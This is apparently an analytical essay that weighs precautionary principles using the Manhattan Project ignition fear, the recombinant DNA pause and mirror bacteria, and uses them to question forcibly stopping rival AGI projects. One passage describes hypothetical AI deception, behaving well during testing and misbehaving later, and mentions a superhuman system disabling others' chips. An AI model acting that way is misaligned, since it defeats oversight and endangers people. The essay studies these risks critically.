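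Critics with a background in biology objected that genetic modification carries no special risk of this kind. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) accuses Taleb and his co-authors of misunderstanding what the label "GMO" covers. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, which replies to other opponents with similar claims, cites a European Commission review of more than 130 research projects. The review concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Uncontrolled spread is also a limited concern, because breeders have removed many of the natural defenses crops would need in the wild. In a ten-year experiment with four crops in 12 habitats, the GM plants were never more invasive or persistent than the ordinary ones.

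In 2014 the blog Debunking Denialism objected, in effect, that the reasoning against GM crops proves too much. It would also condemn ordinary plant breeding, because conventionally bred crops also pass traits to wild relatives, and multinational companies sell their seeds too. Taleb and his co-authors argue that traditional breeding is different because change happens gradually and locally, so a harmful variety dies out before it reaches the whole system. But modern breeders also produce new varieties quickly, some by using radiation to mutate a plant's DNA, and farmers grow those varieties over large areas.

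Taleb's group also questioned whether biologists were the right people to ask. They wrote that a gambler who wants to understand roulette consults a probabilist, not a carpenter. Gelman (2015), a statistician, liked this reply and was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective. The comparison fails, though, because the odds at roulette depend on how the wheel is built. Probability theory shows that repeated exposure to a real risk of ruin ends in ruin, but determining whether a modified corn plant carries such a risk requires evidence about plants, which biologists had.

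Even this strict principle gives little support to a forcible stop. Taleb and his co-authors recommend withdrawing from the dangerous activity and putting up barriers that keep failures local. They warn against taking new action to ward off a threat, because such action is almost guaranteed to have unforeseen consequences and may create new systemic risks. A laboratory can follow this advice by ending its own dangerous research. If it instead uses a superhuman system to disable everyone else's chips, it again risks everything, this time on its own system.

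### Precaution against mere possibilities

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed how a precautionary principle can defeat itself. He separated such principles into the damage they are meant to prevent, the evidence they require and the remedy they prescribe. Suppose a principle requires us to stop any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe. Manson compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard objection is that there might be another god who punishes exactly those believers. Likewise, stopping the activity might itself lead to a catastrophe. A ban on AI research could conceivably cause an economic collapse and then a nuclear war, so a principle that bans the research because of a bare possibility must also rule out the ban.

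*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, defends a narrower version. It builds on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- The people deciding have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
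- The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic threats, and not just anything they can imagine.

Requiring harms to be realistic rules out most far-fetched side effects, which answers most of Manson's objection. Some AI risks may be realistic enough to remain. But an attack on another country's laboratories could realistically start a nuclear war, so a forcible stop also has a terrible worst case, and maximin does not clearly favor it. People who expect AI to cure diseases also care a great deal about the gains, although they would lose less if a halt only delayed the cures. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and rejects the search for a single precautionary principle. It finds that a handful of separate precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better.

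### Igniting the atmosphere

The builders of the atomic bomb had a specific and, at first, realistic reason to fear unbounded harm, and they could calculate whether it would happen. Teller's suggestion that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere alarmed the physicist Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his reaction that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have halted the work if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

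Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. The report therefore cannot have justified that test, but the wartime calculations were probably similar. The main worry was that a bomb would heat the air until nitrogen nuclei began to fuse and release energy. The reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the surroundings.

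Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at around a hundred billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters, and in a fireball that big the electrons would lose still more energy through collisions with light. Even so, the report ended with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

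In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave a firmer answer. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They concluded that no nuclear explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

In 1942 this fear met the scale premise about as well as anything could, and the right response was to work out whether it was true. Physicists could do that because the fear concerned one physical process, which they understood well enough to put an upper limit on the danger. Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s could test some of their fears in a laboratory. Nobody has equations that put a comparable limit on what a future AI might do.

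### When the calculation is wrong

A reassuring calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is really the probability of disaster given that the argument behind the estimate is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

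Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, making it about a thousand times the reported figure. Our estimate of the chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

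They apply this mainly to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but also examine an earlier one, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that the earlier machine would produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

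The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the stars despite natural collisions of the same kind, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had done no harm. But the people who approved the machine had relied on the flawed argument, and the corrected estimate could have been higher.

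Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, they reply, which makes it just as likely that the world would end because someone did not drop it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is a better way of dismissing tiny risks than choosing a numerical cutoff, because it compares acting with not acting. It would also have allowed the first vaccinations, since smallpox was killing many people and nobody had a plausible account of how a vaccine might kill everyone.

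Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters most when its estimate is extreme. The correction might turn a 10 percent risk into 10.001 percent, which is too small a change to alter anyone's view of AI. But it can greatly lower an estimate that disaster is nearly certain. Suppose an argument puts the chance that AGI kills everyone at 99 percent, but there is a 30 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 72 percent. That is still appalling, but the plan for a forcible stop could also be mistaken, and a mistake there could cause the catastrophe that the plan is meant to prevent.

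### Whether the harm from AGI is unbounded

Yudkowsky considers the harm unbounded because a system much more capable than people could kill everyone before anyone could respond. On the If Anyone Builds It site, he and Soares add that betting the whole species is doubly wrong when the field is "woefully immature" and the odds of winning are awful. So they too rely on the probability of harm as well as its scale.

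In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that describes AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research or observation. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war at 10 percent over the next decade is mostly expressing stochastic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how events will unfold, and more observation would do little to reduce it.

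Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same category as the asteroid because the argument that it is a threat rests on assumptions that people can check. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes all the world's resources to make more. They reply that a system so literal-minded would fail long before anyone gave it that much power. Sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down. A more sophisticated AI might behave well during testing and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and there are further safeguards outside the system.

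A speculative risk can still be unbounded, since an asteroid of uncertain course may be large enough to kill everyone. Whether a risk is speculative matters more for deciding what to do about it. If better information could show that the danger is zero, it makes sense to look for that information before attacking anyone. Astronomers can track an asteroid without bringing it closer, but the decisive evidence that a very capable AI is deceptive might be that its deception has succeeded. Biologists have a similar problem with mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because making one to test it would create the danger. Tests on weaker AI systems avoid this problem, but they are informative only if stronger systems fail in the same ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will give AI more responsibility in small steps and stay in control, while Yudkowsky expects that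 at some step the earlier lessons will no longer be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk, because there is no useful group of similar past cases, no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers this kind of objection with the case of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials either, and people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough judgments. Both points are reasonable, and the lack of reliable probabilities is also Gardiner's first condition for taking precautions. But that lack does not determine which precautions to take when a forcible stop might be catastrophic too.

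How far a failure spreads depends partly on how many people rely on the same system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI accidents to do local damage, as accidents at nuclear power plants do, but warn that when many applications use one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them. Taleb and his co-authors make a similar point about growing a single crop everywhere. If the first holder of AGI shut down every rival and the world came to depend on its system, a fault in that system could do unbounded harm, and no independent AI would be left to contain it.

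## Recombinant DNA: a feared catastrophe that could be tested

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA, and some feared an accident that nobody could undo. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with matching ends will join, whatever species they came from. A researcher can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides.

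Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made the first hybrid DNA in 1972 by a laborious method. A year later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier one. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, thought a child could master it.

The fear began with a plan by Berg's group to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry the genes of a tumor virus into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Mertz did not want to be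 the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". Berg decided not to do the experiment.

Some lots of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells, had already exposed people to SV40. By January 1973 the records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. This was only partly reassuring, because none of those people had carried a gut bacterium that kept copying the virus's genes.

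A million deaths would not end civilization, and most of the worried biologists feared epidemics rather than extinction, but they could not put an upper limit on the harm. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, quotes a warning that the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner gave before the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Brenner wrote that, unlike car crashes, accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious", and that if people sped up biological change on a large enough scale, anything that could happen certainly would. His warning comes close to combining the scale and spread premises.

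### The pause

In June 1973 Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire what the new method could do, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, among them Boyer, Cohen and Watson, published a letter in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues made four recommendations:

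1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily defer two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.
2. They should weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, since much of it contains sequences that also occur in tumor viruses.
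3. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from all over the world should meet early the next year to decide how to go on.

The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. They said the pause would end when the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists observed it universally, though nobody could have checked laboratories that worked in secret.

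About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975. Their main idea was to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
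| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the bacterium more harmful, such as most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
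| High | Combinations that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits even with the strictest precautions. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that made a harmful product.

Airlocks can fail, so Brenner argued for a second barrier, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude" and agreed to give them freely to anyone who wanted them. They also treated the risk levels as provisional, to be raised or lowered as evidence came in. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson. He had signed the letter seven months earlier but now wanted to end the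 pause without setting risk levels, and complained that nobody could measure the risks.

### The rules and the town

The NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued its first full guidelines on June 23, 1976. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began hearings on Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci had suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

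The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice Cambridge became the first city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which in effect made the NIH guidelines binding there. The residents had no careers at stake and could have recommended a ban, so their agreement is some evidence in the research's favor. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

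### The experiments that changed minds

Biologists at Asilomar reported that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of accidentally turning K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The same year, researchers discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

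In the most direct test, a team at the NIH used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumors in rodents. The team first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was on its own. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. A thousandth of a microgram or less could still start an infection when injected, but mice that ate microgram quantities, about a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

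For the main experiment, the team spliced the complete polyoma genome into plasmids and put them into a weakened strain of K-12. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and tested for antibodies to polyoma. None of these mice became infected with polyoma. The experiment closely resembled the accident Pollack had feared in 1971, but with an animal that was probably much easier to infect than a person.

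Critics found the choice of experiment too convenient. Grist reports the objections of the historian Susan Wright, who drew on the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more sense scientifically but would be a political mistake. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that the weakened bacteria did give some test animals tumors. The mouse result is good evidence that gut bacteria are poor carriers of a tumor virus, but we can learn little from it about adding a toxin gene to a hardy strain that thrives in people.

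The NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978, after American researchers had carried out hundreds of recombinant DNA studies, and then revised them about every three months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted for a broad exemption for work in E. coli K-12. Some biologists thought this premature because disabled strains had survived in human volunteers better than expected, and nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobes that make up most gut bacteria. These objections were reasonable in 1979, though the later safety record makes them look excessive.

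### Judges in their own case

Nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter, signed by several molecular biologists, that the profession could not regulate itself wisely without the public. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, since this was a decision for society. Cobb thinks the scientists accepted rules largely because they feared harsher ones from the federal government.

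Some also had money at stake. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb believes that if this had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the Asilomar model protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later.

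The scientists' conflict of interest is a reason to suspect that they set the rules too loosely. But they had stopped their own work before anyone forced them to, and many soon thought they had been too strict. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time but would not say whether he would do it again.

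### The weapons nobody discussed

The organizers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they feared an alarmist overreaction and justified the omission by citing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which was supposed to have dealt with the matter.

The Soviet Union was breaking the treaty it had signed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the second generation of the Soviet program to about 1972, when the leadership decided to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses into better weapons than natural strains. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and its scientists had "played the military card" to get the new methods into the country. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation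 at Asilomar took part in the program. At the end of the meeting, the delegation's spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the program grew to nearly 50 civilian institutes and production plants, plus five military facilities. Outsiders learned its full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992, but Zilinskas thinks parts of it survive in Russia.

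This is the best evidence in the episode for the delay premise. The pause and the treaty restrained people who were willing to comply, while an unwilling government carried on in secret. It also limits what we can conclude from the polyoma experiments, which tested whether an accident with a weak laboratory strain would spread a tumor virus. A weapons designer would start with a dangerous organism and select for traits that made it more dangerous.

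About 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, and this time weapons were one of the five main themes. They also discussed mirror bacteria, but said little about gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. They published 27 "entreaties" rather than trying to agree on rules, and each entreaty needed the support of only about a tenth of those present.

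Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that in 1975 so few people did the work that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he thinks the stakes are higher. Cobb, who is more hopeful about restraint, concludes from both meetings that no technology is inevitable, but that people have to decide before large commercial interests form.

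### What the argument would have ordered in 1975

After Asilomar, the United States had the most molecular biologists and would soon have the safest bacteria. An American official who applied the proliferation argument would have concluded that the country should close everyone else's laboratories, by sabotage or attack if necessary, and keep them closed.

The spread premise looked sound, since the technique was easy and scientists published every improvement. The scale premise was uncertain. Nobody could rule out a contagious accident, but the Asilomar participants also thought many of the hazards might turn out smaller than they feared. The defense premise already looked weak, because weakened bacteria were expected to make the work much safer, and the people developing them intended to give them away, which is nearly the opposite of disarming rivals. The delay premise was more plausible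 than most people knew, because the Soviet Union had a secret program. The power premise was plainly false, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and nobody could have closed its laboratories without risking a war.

Two of the premises were weak or false by the standards of the time, so the order to attack did not follow. Recombinant DNA is therefore not a close enough parallel to refute the argument about AGI. It does show how much could go wrong if someone treated the scale premise as settled while it was still open. Fredrickson points out that the experiments scientists had prohibited as potentially dangerous were the ones needed to provide the answers. A permanent ban would have prevented anyone from finding out that it was unnecessary.

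A permanent ban would also have meant giving up large benefits. Bacteria and yeast with human genes now make most of the world's insulin, which manufacturers used to extract from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Diabetics would still have had animal insulin under a ban, so not every life that insulin saves would have been lost. The recombinant hepatitis B vaccine also had a predecessor, made from the blood of infected people, but gene therapies for inherited diseases had none. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it relaxed the rules, insists that a fair judgment of Asilomar must ignore both these later benefits and the later absence of disasters. But the participants already hoped for insulin from bacteria and for gene therapy, so even in 1975 people could foresee some of the benefits that a permanent ban would have prevented.

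The temporary stop worked because small experiments could reveal the danger without causing a catastrophe. If the polyoma bacteria had infected the mice, the mice would have fallen sick in a sealed laboratory, and other researchers would have faced stricter rules. Defenders of the proliferation argument deny that anyone could safely run such a test on the first AGI capable of killing everyone.

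## Mirror bacteria: stopping before the capability exists

Biologists settled much of the argument over recombinant DNA by making the organism they feared and feeding it to mice in a sealed laboratory. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying this with mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Five years earlier, some of them had hoped to create such bacteria.

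### Why handedness matters

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that have the same atoms joined in the same order but are mirror images, like left and right hands. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. In living things, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). Biological molecules work largely by fitting together, so a protein of the wrong handedness cannot attach to its usual partners. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares this to her left glove not fitting her right hand.

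The parts of a mirror bacterium would all have the opposite handedness, so they would fit one another but fit badly with the rest of the living world, including most of what kills bacteria. A virus that infects ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell's machinery could not read the virus's genes. Microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest a mirror cell.

The immune system might also fail to notice mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the steps that come before antibodies, in which immune cells detect an invader and take hold of it. Both steps rely on proteins that have their own handedness, so an infection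 might be well advanced before the body responded. Plants and other animals depend on similar recognition, which is why the scientists feared for crops and wild species as well as people.

### How the people who wanted mirror cells changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favorites. The cells might reveal something about the origin of life and make drugs that the immune system would leave alone. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that nobody in the room specialized in immunology or infectious disease. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but mirror organisms then seemed too remote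 to worry about.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took up the question again with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looks for neglected catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping he would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. By late 2023 a larger group was asking specialists to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Adamala, who had shared an NSF grant to explore the technology, came to believe it. So did Glass, who realized that much of his work over 20 years might be helping to bring about the catastrophe.

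A warning from people who gave up a project they wanted carries more weight than one from lifelong opponents of biotechnology. Their funding is a reason for some caution, though, because people paid by a foundation to look for possible catastrophes may report more of them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that some of the scientists set up to continue the work.

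### What they asked for

The group published its conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. The article's 38 signers came from ten countries and included Craig Venter, a pioneer of genome sequencing, and Jack Szostak, a chemist who studies the origin of life. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. They wanted a ban on research aimed at creating them and asked funders not to support it. Several of the signers wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for bans and normally defend scientists' freedom to follow their curiosity.

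They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules. The body's enzymes break down mirror peptides (short proteins) slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, as the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains. A mirror peptide might be toxic, but it cannot reproduce, so any harm would be limited.

The signers thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. Researchers estimate 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) still gives 10 to 30 years. The Harvard geneticist George Church is more worried. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he said that "somebody who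 is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. That would only be a start, though, and Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond the reach of present science.

### Would mirror bacteria thrive?

Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts both that anyone will make mirror organisms soon and that they would do much harm. He told Ornes that, among threats to the human race, this one is "about position 382 on my list". One reason for doubt is that a mirror cell might starve, because much of what bacteria eat has a handedness that the cell could not use. The usual reply is that some nutrients have no handedness. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports a workshop participant's warning that cells able to live on these might be dangerous in the wild.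 Esvelt adds that even if the first version were fragile, others could make hardier ones.

Other critics argue that the immune system could detect mirror bacteria better than the warning suggests. Sugar chains called glycans occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, even on ordinary pathogens, and the immune system recognizes both. This is good evidence that handedness alone does not hide a molecule from the immune system. But the immune system can also detect an ordinary pathogen by its many molecules of the usual handedness, and a mirror bacterium would carry almost none.

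The September 2025 workshop had 26 presentations and did not resolve the dispute. Participants listed open questions, including how quickly the immune system would respond, whether natural predators would eat mirror cells, and whether the cells could survive outdoors at all. One participant raised survivorship bias, since biologists know how bacteria live in the wild from species that succeeded, while the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. Even Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, says in IFLScience that there is not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

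Researchers can safely test some of these questions by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins and seeing whether the cells react, and the critics want more experiments of this kind. A strong reaction would weaken the case for a ban and a weak one would strengthen it, though a weak reaction would not show how a living population would grow and evolve in soil or in an animal. The direct test would require making the bacteria, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that the first successful experiment might also be the point when containment becomes impossible. That may be too pessimistic about a sealed laboratory, since researchers already contain dangerous natural pathogens, but those pathogens rarely threaten everyone if they escape.

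The scale premise is therefore uncertain here, but it rests on more than the bare possibility of disaster that Manson criticized. There is a specific mechanism, and specialists who tried to refute the premise ended up agreeing with it. Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is which kind of mirror bacterium would be worst, and that a small fraction of the economy isn't worth risking the whole human future. Ellington and the workshop's list of open questions suggest he is too confident about the biology. His conclusion could still be right, because the research is worth so little compared with what might go wrong.

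### The response up to late 2026

The campaign has persuaded funders and advisers. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and ECOticias reports that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, will not fund work aimed at mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued a brief on the risks. The proceedings of the National Academies workshop record only the views of individual speakers and do not endorse a ban on the Academies' behalf.

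In July the United States Government (2026) published a policy that bars federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research, including the "creation of mirror organisms", though most of the research it covers is on pathogens. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal grants and their eligibility for new life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not stop privately funded work. Doing that would take further legislation, according to the policy. By September no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

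Scientists still disagree about where a ban should begin. Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from an organism. At the workshop, some participants wanted clear stopping points, while one thought it was too early to draw up guidelines.

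It is also unclear whether everyone has stopped. Members of the campaign wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, but they do not make clear whether any laboratory still has that goal. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes near-unanimous agreement that nobody should create mirror life but finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect.

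### The five premises

If the signers are right about the biology, mirror bacteria satisfy the scale premise, because a small escaped population could multiply and spread around the world. The defense premise looks strong too. The technical report considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria but, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, concludes that this would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

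The spread premise is false for now, because nobody can make mirror bacteria and only well-funded groups with rare skills could try. It may become true later. According to the technical report, ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror bacteria if nobody objected, and the UN board notes that progress with mirror molecules could make the bacteria cheaper to create. Once one laboratory had succeeded, others might need only a sample to grow their own.

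Nobody has really tested the delay premise. Scientists agreed to stop before companies had invested much and before any of them could make mirror bacteria. The agreement will be harder to keep if a laboratory comes within a year or two of success. A secret government program like the Soviet one is also possible, though a disease that would kill the attacker's own population makes a poor weapon. Kalra and colleagues worry more broadly about people who reject the warnings, trust their own containment, or wrongly believe they could control such a weapon.

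Yudkowsky's plan needs safe AGI because AGI is supposed to supply the power to stop other AGI projects. This power premise has no close counterpart for mirror bacteria, which would not help their owner find or close anyone else's laboratory, so there is no reason to build them first. A state that wanted to stop mirror life by force would use inspectors, police or, in the worst case, ordinary weapons.

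Kalra and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of a forcible stop. They want the United States to share risk assessments with other scientific powers, especially China, and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects another country of pursuing it. They argue that secrecy is impractical and that rivalry could provoke the work everyone should avoid.

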